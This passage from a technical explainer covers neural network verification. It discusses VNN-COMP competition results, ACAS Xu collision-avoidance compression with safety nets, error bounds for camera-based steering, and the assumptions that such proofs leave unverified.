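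### Why some networks are hard to verify

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but, as with exact Lipschitz constants, every known method of finding one or showing that none exists is impractically slow on some networks.

The proof turns the logic problem 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding the outputs of one such unit per clause gives the number of failed clauses.

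The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network has a second output that rules these out. For each variable x, it adds

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both outputs zero is therefore a solution to the logic problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and computer scientists have found no method that is.

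NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Half of the problems had solutions, and three verifiers settled all 100 networks. Another, PyRAT, found a counterexample in all 50 networks that had one but proved only 9 of the other 50 safe, a task that requires accounting for every input rather than finding one that fails.

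### What a verdict means

Interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound, which means that, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, their limits always contain the true range of outputs, so whatever they prove is true. They aren't complete, because their limits may stay too wide to settle a question however long the program runs.

Reluplex and mixed-integer programming are both sound and complete for ReLU networks, and so is branch and bound if it splits on ReLUs and solves the final subproblems exactly. Completeness is possible because the network is a linear function once the sign of every unit's sum is fixed, and there are only finitely many combinations of signs. Smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent are not exactly linear over any range of inputs, so a verifier may never prove a true claim about such a network if the claim holds with no margin.

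A timeout means the verifier reached no verdict. It isn't evidence that the network is safe or unsafe, so a safety case has to treat the claim as unproved. The calculation may still be useful, because the highest upper limit among the pieces holds for the whole range. For example, a verifier that had used intervals on each quarter of the range from 0 to 1 could stop and still guarantee that f ≤ 0.75.

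Timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds per image to prove that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 of its full range could not change the network's answer. For one network, it succeeded on 66.0% of 10,000 images and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version, it succeeded on 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true share of robust answers is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so either could be more robust.

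### From an output bound to an error bound

An output bound doesn't show that the output is right. For that, the verifier has to compare the network with a reference function. Suppose f is meant to approximate

g(x) = x − x²/2

which also rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. Comparing the two ranges reveals almost nothing. Both functions lie between 0 and 0.5, so as far as the ranges show, the error f − g could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

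Dividing the inputs helps. In the right half, f is 0.5 and g lies between 0.375 and 0.5, so the error is between 0 and 0.125. In the left half, f ranges from 0 to 0.5 and g from 0 to 0.375, which still allows errors from −0.375 to 0.5. More cuts would narrow this, but it is quicker to enclose the reference function between straight lines too, and subtract before looking for the extremes. In the left half,

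0.75x ≤ g(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.03125

and f = x. The error is therefore at most 0.25x, which is never more than 0.125, and at least 0.25x − 0.03125, which is never less than −0.03125. The same steps in the right half give the same two limits. This proves that f is never more than 0.125 above the reference or 0.03125 below it. The true error runs from 0 to 0.125, so the upper limit is exact.

The same procedure works for larger networks. The analyst divides the inputs into regions, encloses the reference function in each one, subtracts it from the network's output and takes the worst result. If the reference is a table with a single value per cell, the enclosure is that value. If it consists of straight pieces, the analyst can build it into the network as extra units and bound the difference directly. Sidrane and colleagues did this for the fuel tank's physics. Unlike the cells of a Lipschitz grid,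 the regions can be as large as the bounds allow, but a finely divided reference table still requires many of them.

Some of the competition's problems have this form. In one group, networks predict where a record lies in a database. Each question gives a range of search keys and a range of positions that the prediction must stay within, so the output bound also bounds the prediction error. In another group, LinearizeNN, the verifier must determine whether a controller stays within a set margin of a linear formula, with a different formula for each region. The file format for the questions couldn't relate outputs to inputs, so the proposers added connections that carried the inputs through to the output. In 2025, six of the seven verifiers answered all 60 LinearizeNN questions. The new version of the format, which most verifiers could read in 2026, allows questions about several networks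 at once, so an analyst can compare two networks directly.

All of this requires a reference function, which image classifiers lack. Most of the competition's questions about images therefore concern robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one image change slightly. A proof of robustness applies only to that image and slight variations of it.

### The 2025 competition

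Researchers have held VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, every year since 2020. Participants and others propose groups of problems, called benchmarks, and the teams vote on which to include. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. A team whose verifier reports a violation must supply an input that causes it.

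The main track in 2025 had 2,699 questions across 16 benchmarks. The organisers scored the results twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it broke the claim with no numerical tolerance when they reran it, and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

| Verifier | Questions solved (first scoring) | Wrong answers (first scoring) | Wrong answers (second scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
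| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised slopes with branch and bound. It solved 95% of the questions, but such percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. A single benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights and biases, supplied 1,080 of them, and without it the share is 92%. On image classifiers with a few million weights and 100 categories, the share was only 64.5%, but the proposers had removed every question that plain CROWN could answer.

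The collision-avoidance benchmark is a better measure of progress because its questions date from the time of Reluplex. Answering them originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three verifiers answered all 186 questions within the 116-second limit.

The first scoring missed many wrong answers. Every question in the SoundnessBench benchmark has a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof must be wrong, but NeuralSAT earned points for 12 claimed proofs there and CORA for 18. On the 100-category image benchmark, NNV got credit for proofs on 190 of the 200 questions, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200. At least 19 questions therefore had two contradictory answers that both counted as correct. One of NNV's methods uses conformal prediction and offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the discrepancy. The second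 scoring caught all of these errors.

SobolBox, a black-box tool, samples a network's outputs without using the weights, searches for the extremes, and reports a claim as true if the sampled range stays within the limit. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On the benchmark with 1,080 questions, SobolBox gave 403 wrong answers according to the second scoring, nearly all of them for claims it had reported as true. The networks were small, with 30 inputs, which is about as favourable as conditions get for sampling. The samples were useful for finding counterexamples but did not reliably show that a claim was true.

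### What is in reach in 2026

The 2026 competition was larger, with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions in the main track. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 questions (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also one of the competition's organisers, created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck had no recorded wrong answers, α,β-CROWN had one, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a bug that garbled its counterexamples.

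Comparing α,β-CROWN with a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs against 1,982. The comparison isn't entirely fair because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but a single set of straight lines is still not enough for most of the proofs.

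The verifiers can now handle fully connected and convolutional networks, networks with connections that skip layers, image generators, a simplified object detector and small vision transformers. The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and about 150,000 inputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it, some of which let only a single pixel vary. It settled only 62.5% of the questions about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each, but those questions let every pixel vary slightly, and the proposers had again removed the easy ones. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the input range matters at least as much, because a wider range makes more units unstable.

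The transformers were also unusually simple, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60% on ordinary images. The main track includes no full-size language model. The benchmark on chatbot safety uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifiers check only the small network that classifies the list. The proof covers a box of such lists around each sentence, built from rewordings that the benchmark's proposers generated. If the language model turns another rewording into a list outside the box, the proof doesn't cover that rewording.

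## What have error bounds established for collision avoidance and camera steering?

Error bounds are easiest to judge when a complete reference function exists. Aircraft collision avoidance has one, because engineers had computed a table of recommended manoeuvres before anyone trained a network to imitate it. No such table exists for steering a car from camera images, so researchers have had to find the right answers in other ways.

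### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues advisories to climb or descend. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the Federal Aviation Administration has accepted ACAS Xa, Europe approved it in March 2025, and it is replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also recommend turns. Both were designed to use tables of scores and no neural network.

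To build such a table, designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. A computer then works backwards from the outcomes to score every action in every state, with penalties for both collisions and disruptive alerts. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

The table for turns covers seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their separation in altitude, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the size of the grid at 120 million points. Each point has scores for five advisories, which are to do nothing ("clear of conflict") or to turn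 left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. These 600 million scores take up more than 2 GB, even after the designers thinned the original table by a factor of 180. Older certified avionics needed something under about 120 MB. Ordinary compression had worked for the airliner tables, but it couldn't shrink this one enough without harming performance.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. It had about 600,000 constants and took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Training on the usual squared error worked badly, because the two best scores are often close and a small error can swap them. They got better results by adding a penalty whenever the network scored the best advisory too low or another one too high. With this change, the network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% before. Its advisory differed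 from the table's at 2.02% of all grid points.

The single network took 50 times as long to run as a table look-up, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, each handling one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. They tested the small networks and the table in 10 million simulated encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without enough separation in altitude. The networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.47, so the networks were about as safe on average. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

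### What the early proofs covered

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a solver to prove statements about how the prototype ACAS Xu networks behave over whole ranges of encounters, whereas an average over simulated encounters doesn't limit what a network will do in any particular one. The prototype networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse.

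Christensen and colleagues count ten properties in that first study. One requires the network to order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Genin, Papusha and colleagues give another example in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, which is that the network should not raise an alert about a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft. These properties only limit the network's output on a single run, and they don't compare the network with the table. The real system runs once a second, and a series of advisories that are each reasonable could still end in a collision.

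Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole sequence is safe. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They also rounded the network's inputs to a grid, so that one run gives the advisory for every state in a grid cell.

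They divided the possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time. At every step, they kept only the earlier states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the near-collision. If a chain reached back to a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the system had failed to prevent that near-collision. If every chain ended before reaching that distance, the system was safe.

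The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the same failures occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding the inputs. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network ordered a turn that took it back in, causing a near-collision that would not otherwise have happened. In another, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the aircraft met. The intruder's bearing had just passed from −180° to 180°, a large jump in the input even though the direction is the same. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump also causes errors in their own networks, and suggest giving a network the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

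Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs never allows a near-collision when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, at least when positions are checked once a second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It doesn't apply to the original networks, which use unrounded inputs. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found an encounter at 964 feet per second in which the original networks failed too.

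This failure would have been very hard to find by random simulation. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft's vertical separation was shrinking. Only about seven ended in a near-collision, and the aircraft was flying no faster than 343 feet per second in all of those. But they tested only the networks, so the fault could lie in the table or in the networks' imitation of it.

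### Storing the disagreements

Engineers can find imitation errors by comparing the network with the table throughout the table's range. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) did this for part of the range and added a "safety net" to correct the disagreements.

They divided the inputs into boxes with edges at the table's grid values. For each box, they listed the table's advisories at its corners and used verifiers to determine which advisories the network could give anywhere inside. A box passed if the network could give only advisories on the list. DeepPoly, a fast method that uses straight-line bounds, settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Slower exact solvers, including Reluplex, took two days or more on the rest.

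Damour and colleagues stored the table's answer for every box that did not pass. In flight, a checking module checks whether the current state is in a stored box. If it is, the system uses the table's answer. Otherwise, it runs the network. This works even with a poor network, although a worse network requires storing more boxes.

The study covered 304,000 boxes with three inputs, the distance and the two angles. The two aircraft were at the same altitude and flew at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues report that the best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases and that the stored extracts took up less than 200 kB. Agreement fell at shorter distances, where a wrong advisory is most dangerous. The overall percentages are higher because about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict" when the intruder is more than 10,000 feet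 away, and these are easy to reproduce.

Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds at values they considered the worst case most of the time, but a proof for one pair of speeds doesn't strictly cover any other. Letting the speeds vary would raise the number of boxes to about 37 billion. The same computers would need more than 600 years to check them all, at two days per 304,000 boxes.

### Checking every grid point

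In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a simpler version that needs no verifier. They used two open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes: HCAS, which orders turns, and VCAS, which orders climbs and descents. They trained the networks on the full tables, with no test set, because the task is to memorise a known table. They then ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network got it wrong.

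| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points at which the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes. The VCAS total differs from the sum by 0.01 because of rounding.)

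Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, which gives a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables than the full system. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. These Safety Nets return only the best advisory, so a list with one byte per grid point would do the same job in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case.

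Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact way of storing the corrections would shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB, a modest saving over the plain list. They also warn that the sizes they report don't represent a production system, whose grid could be up to four orders of magnitude larger. The experiment shows that the corrections work, but how much memory they would save at full scale is still unknown.

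The two studies' guarantees also differ. Damour and colleagues' guarantee covers every state inside a box, so the network can use the aircraft's readings directly. However, in about 13% of the boxes, the corners have different advisories, and the guarantee allows the network to give any of them.

Christensen and colleagues' guarantee covers only the grid points. Their system therefore rounds every reading to the nearest grid point first, as Bak and Tran did, so the network receives only checked inputs. But the grid can be coarse. HCAS has angles in steps of 9° and, far from the intruder, distances in steps of up to 8,000 feet, so quite different encounters can receive the same advisory. A network that outputs only the best advisory also discards the scores. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu uses these scores to allow for uncertain sensor readings and to combine the advice about several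 intruders.

Both guarantees also assume that the table is right, but unlike the ten Reluplex properties, they check the network against a complete specification.

### Tiling a road scene

A Safety Net requires a correct answer for every box or grid point, and nobody can tabulate those answers for images. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by dividing up the scenes that produce the images rather than the images.

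Their network estimates a camera's position on a road from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. The scene is artificial, with a straight road, a centreline, two side lines and a black sky. Only the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle vary. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units of about 5 centimetres each, and the angle from −60° to 60°. A geometric calculation produces the image for any offset and angle, so the correct answer for each image is known.

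Yang and Rinard's method, Tiler, divides the possible offsets and angles into tiles, here 0.1 units by 0.1°. Within a tile, the true offset lies between the tile's edges, l and u. Tiler then calculates the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take as the camera moves around within the tile. These pixel ranges define a box of images, and a mixed-integer solver finds the lowest and highest offsets, l′ and u′, that the network can output for any image in the box. The error anywhere in the tile is at most

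max(u′ − l, u − l′)

For example, if the true offset is between 10.0 and 10.1 and the network's output is between 9.5 and 10.8, the error can't exceed 0.8. Tiler treats the angle the same way. The largest bound over all the tiles then holds for every image the camera can take.

The calculation covered 960,000 tiles and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the network's offset is never wrong by more than 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and its angle never by more than 7.13°. When Yang and Rinard sampled images, the largest errors they found were 9.12 units and 4.08°, so the true worst cases lie between the two sets of figures. But in 99% of the range, the offset error is guaranteed to be at most 2.65 units. The large bounds mostly occur where the network actually performs badly, so a map of the bounds also shows developers where to improve it.

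Part of the gap between the bounds and the sampled errors comes from the method. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, the width of a tile. The box of images also contains combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. Smaller tiles reduce both effects, but there are more of them to check. Tiles much larger than 0.2 also took longer, because they made more ReLU units unstable, which made each problem harder to solve.

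Yang and Rinard present this as the first proof that a network's output is correct within a tolerance for every input of interest. Zakrzewski had already proposed much the same guarantee for fuel gauges, also using a grid over physical states instead of sensor readings. Yang and Rinard's advance was to apply the idea to images. Their network has 1,024 inputs, but the grid needs only two dimensions because only two things vary in the scene.

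If the camera's height could also take 100 values, the calculation would take about two months instead of 15 hours. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few variables and an exact model of how the sensor works. A real road has traffic, worn markings and changing light, and nobody has an exact formula for the resulting image.

The boxes could also be used while the system is running, to detect images the proof doesn't cover. If a new image falls outside all of the boxes, the system could hand over to something else. An image inside a box gets an output within that box's proved limits, but if no camera position could produce that image, there is no right answer to compare the output with.

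### Blending clear and degraded images

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) also describes images with very few variables. At each point on the road, the only variable is the strength of a disturbance such as fog.

The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a network steered a car at a constant 20 miles per hour using images from a single front camera. The two roads were a highway and an urban arterial with tighter bends. For each road, one network was trained in clear conditions only and another in a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks were small, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units.

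At each chosen position on the road, the simulator renders the same view twice, once clear and once degraded. The images in between are blends:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded − x_clear)

Here x stands for all the pixel values in an image, and s is the strength of the degradation, from 0 to 1. At s = 0.5, every pixel is halfway between its clear and degraded values. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering output in each, so the bounds cover every strength from the clear image to the degraded one.

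In the usual robustness question, every pixel can vary independently, and a range wide enough to turn day into night would also include images that no camera could take. A blend avoids most of this problem, though it may not match what a camera records in lighter fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well. They abandoned it because it changed the network's steering far more than the simulator's own fog did.

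### From lane width to steering angle

The verifier bounds a steering output, but safety depends on the car's position in its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, to spare on each side. If the steering is wrong by a small constant angle Δ, the car gradually turns away from the lane's direction. After T seconds, it has moved sideways by

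y = v²T²Δ / 2L

where v is its speed (8.94 metres per second) and L is the distance between its axles (3.005 metres).

Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds, based on how much steering bias made the car leave its lane on the highway, and used the same value for the arterial road. With y equal to 0.668 metres, Δ is about 0.84°. The network outputs steering as a fraction of a 70° maximum, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

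Ghalan and colleagues compare this tolerance with the average shift in steering over the route. At each position, the verifier bounds how far the degraded image can shift the network's steering from its output for the clear image. The average gives each shift a plus or minus sign for direction and allows the strength of the degradation to differ at every position. They call a network certified if no combination of strengths can push the average beyond the tolerance. They first tried a limit on the worst single image, but it rejected networks that drove well.

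### Driven and certified results

Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps for each combination of network, road and condition. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the certificate is trivial because there is no disturbance.

| Road | Training | Condition | Furthest from lane centre (limit 2.19 ft) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 1.32 ft | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left lane | No |
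| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | No |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.37 ft | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.85 ft | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.54 ft | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 1.95 ft | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 1.00 ft | No |
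| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 2.19 ft | Yes |

The calculation matched the driving results in ten of the twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. It matched in four of the six arterial cases, which are the fairer test because Ghalan and colleagues chose T from the highway results.

The verdicts did not reliably indicate how much margin the car had. On the arterial, the mixed-trained network was certified for low sun, where the car strayed the full 2.19 feet allowed, but not for night, where it strayed at most 1.00 foot. One reason is that the calculation measures the change from the network's own steering in clear conditions, which may itself be wrong. With the same network, the car strayed 1.30 feet on a clear day.

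### Worse at half strength

On the arterial, the network trained only in clear conditions would have passed a check limited to clear and full-strength images. Full fog shifted its average steering by 0.69 times the tolerance, and full low sun by 0.37 times. But the shift exceeded the tolerance at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance for fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times for low sun at s = 0.60.

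The fog figure is just over the limit, and reducing T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would raise the tolerance enough to include it. The low-sun figure would stay over the limit unless T fell to about 1.35 seconds.

Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane in fog and low sun. They can't be the full explanation, because the fog and low sun were at full strength on those laps, and the average shift at full strength was within the tolerance. The average may have hidden a large error on one part of the road. The verifier checked 133 positions on the arterial, about 1.6 seconds apart. By the formula above, a steering error of ten times the tolerance at two successive positions would take the car well out of its lane but add only 0.15 of the tolerance to the average.

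The certificate therefore proves a limit on the average change in steering, and the driven laps are the only evidence of how that limit relates to staying in the lane. Nobody has yet driven laps at the intermediate strengths to see whether the car leaves its lane there too, but Ghalan and colleagues plan to.

### Two refusals that were not loose bounds

The mixed-trained network stayed in its lane on the arterial in fog and at night, but Ghalan and colleagues' method did not certify it for either condition. To find out whether loose bounds were the reason, they searched for actual strengths of fog and darkness, one for each position, that would shift the network's average steering by more than the tolerance. They found sets that shifted it by 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. The network produces these outputs, so the claim that the shift stays within the tolerance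 was false, and no sound verifier could have proved it.

The driven laps didn't show this because the simulator applies the same strength to the whole road, and no single strength took the average past the tolerance. The certificate was much stricter because it covered strengths that change at every position.

Ghalan and colleagues note that ten strengths at each of 133 positions would give 10^133 combinations, far too many to drive. But finding the worst average among them would take only 1,330 runs of the network, because each position contributes separately to the average and the worst of its ten strengths can be found independently. Unlike this search, the proof also covers all the strengths between those ten.

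Whether the refusals matter in practice depends on how fog and darkness vary along a real road. Fog thickens and thins, but the positions are only about 14 metres apart, and the strengths of fog or darkness that break the limit all push the steering the same way. A narrower claim that caps how much the strength can change from one position to the next might be true and provable, but engineers would need measurements of real fog to justify the cap.

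## What does a proved error bound leave unverified?

A cap on how quickly fog changes would be an assumption about the world, which engineers could support only by measuring fog. Every error bound depends on assumptions like this. Some are about the tank or the road, and others are about the computer that runs the network or the program that produced the proof. If one of them is false, the network can exceed a proved limit even though the mathematics is correct.

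### A wrong reference

Zakrzewski's guarantee for noisy fuel gauges holds only if the simulation reproduces the sensors' readings accurately, the noise stays within its assumed limits, and the true state of the tank lies inside the box that the grid covers. Even then, the bound limits only the difference between the gauge's output and the fuel mass in the simulation. Zakrzewski warns that a network trained on an inaccurate simulation will also be inaccurate. The proof can't reveal this error, because the reference it compares the network against contains the same error.

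Suppose the design model of the tank omits a pump that takes up 50 litres. When fuel covers the pump, the simulation counts about 40 kg of fuel that isn't there. A network that imitates the simulation perfectly would have a proved error of zero and still read about 40 kg too high.

One of Zakrzewski's remedies is to widen the noise limits to cover any difference between the real and simulated readings. In the earlier example, nine readings with up to 0.01 of noise each added 0.09 to the bound. If the simulated readings could also be wrong by 0.01 each, the analyst would double the limits to 0.02, which would add 0.18 to the bound instead. But this wouldn't help with the missing pump, which makes the simulated mass wrong but not the simulated pressures.

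Zakrzewski therefore accepts that certifiers may have to examine the simulation and the physical sensors as well as the network. For the fuel gauge, engineers could put weighed amounts of fuel into a real tank, tilt it and compare the results with the simulation. These tests would cover only the amounts and angles that the engineers try.

A smaller, additional error comes from the look-up tables that Zakrzewski's proof compares with the network, since these tables approximate the simulation's functions. The patent omits this error because the industry already accepts such tables, but a complete calculation would add it to the bound.

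### Inputs outside the proved range

Suppose the proof covers roll angles up to 30° and the aircraft banks at 40°. If roll is one of the network's inputs, the software can clip it by replacing 40° with 30° before running the network. The network then receives only inputs that the proof covers, so its output stays within the proved bounds. But the output's error may exceed the proved error bound, because the fuel has still shifted as it does in a 40° bank. The software should therefore also warn the crew whenever it clips an input.

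Clipping is harder for a gauge that works from noisy sensors, because the bound is proved for a box of tank states and the software has only the sensor readings. Limiting each reading to its normal range would still let through combinations that no state of the tank could produce. A stricter check would search for a state inside the box whose simulated readings match the real ones to within the noise limits. If no such state exists, at least one of Zakrzewski's three conditions has failed. But a match doesn't show that all three hold, because a blocked sensor could make the readings resemble those from a different amount of fuel.

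For camera images, developers rarely have an exact model to search. They can instead use out-of-distribution detection, which scores how unusual each input is compared with the training examples and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms.

Usually the only evidence that such a detector works is test results, which depend on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. A detector that catches 99% of snowy images might still miss a road with misleading markings, and testers can't include conditions that nobody has thought of. A monitor can't easily check the network's answers directly either, because, as *Science of Safe AI* points out, the right answer isn't available while the system is running. The workshop's report also notes that every new patient may differ from a medical system's training data. An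 alarm for unusual inputs could then sound so often that doctors would ignore it.

With a detector added, the claim becomes that the error stays within the bound unless the detector misses an input outside the proved range. Only tests can measure how often that happens.

### What the property leaves out

A proof that a car steers correctly at every level of brightness doesn't cover a road whose lane marking has worn away, because the analyst let the brightness vary but kept the marking in every image.

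Ghalan and colleagues had to leave rain out of their steering study because the simulator draws it partly at random, so a blend of one dry and one wet image can't represent it. Their proofs cover steering but not speed. *Science of Safe AI* makes the broader criticism that research on image classifiers often considers only small changes to the pixels, whereas the disturbances that matter in practice include rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

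A network can also satisfy a safety property without doing its job. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, distinguish the functional requirement that a temperature should settle around 30°C from the safety requirement that it must never exceed 60°C. A controller that always ran its cooling fans at full speed might meet the safety requirement but fail the functional one.

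Fink and colleagues, who work on control systems for CERN's particle accelerators, describe a procedure, taken from recent standards, for writing such properties. A safety engineer derives a general requirement from a risk analysis. A control engineer turns it into limits on physical quantities, and a specialist in formal methods translates those into a form a verifier can read. Fink and colleagues warn that the three often misunderstand one another because their fields use different terms, so the procedure may take several rounds.

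A verifier can't detect a missing requirement. Engineers have to find it by looking for hazards or by testing the system in conditions chosen independently of the proved property.

### Errors that build up over time

A network that controls something affects its own later inputs. If it steers a car slightly to the left, the next camera image comes from a position further left. A bound on the error in one output doesn't show where the car will be after a hundred outputs.

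Closed-loop reachability addresses this by calculating every state the system could reach. It requires a model of the plant, the thing being controlled, such as the car. The calculation starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output over that set, and uses the plant model to find the set of possible next states. It then repeats these steps for as long as required.

For example, let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose the network should halve this distance at every step but has a proved error of up to 0.1. The next distance is then

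0.5x + e, where e is between −0.1 and 0.1

If the car's position x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.6 and 0.6 after one step, between −0.4 and 0.4 after two, and eventually within about 0.2 of the centre. But if nothing pulled the car back towards the centre, errors of 0.1 per step could move it 10 units in 100 steps. The bound on a single output is the same in both cases, so it doesn't by itself show whether the car stays near the centre.

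In steering, errors can build up even faster, because the sideways movement in Ghalan and colleagues' formula grows with the square of the time. An error that uses up the 0.668 metres of spare room in 1.85 seconds would move the car 2.67 metres in twice that time.

The calculated set can also grow when the real one doesn't. In the example, the network's correction ranges from −0.6 to 0.6 over the starting range. If the analyst adds this range to x without tracking which correction goes with which position, the result is −1.6 to 1.6 after one step and −2.5 to 2.5 after two. Interval propagation has the same problem inside a network, but here it gets worse with every time step. Some tools reduce it by carrying polynomials through both the network and the plant model. According to Fink and colleagues, most methods of this type cover only a limited number of steps, and the plant model has to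 be in a form that the network verifier can handle.

An analyst can sometimes prove that a system is safe for all time. In the example, every x between −1 and 1 leads to another x between −1 and 1, so the car can never leave that range. A barrier function extends this argument to more complicated systems. It assigns a number to each state, and the analyst proves that no step can take the system from the safe side of some value to the unsafe side. This claim is about a single step, so ordinary network verifiers can sometimes check it. Fink and colleagues report that finding a suitable function for a large network is still a research problem.

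Whichever method the analyst uses, the result depends on the plant model. A proof that assumes dry tyres may not hold on ice.

### Between the grid points

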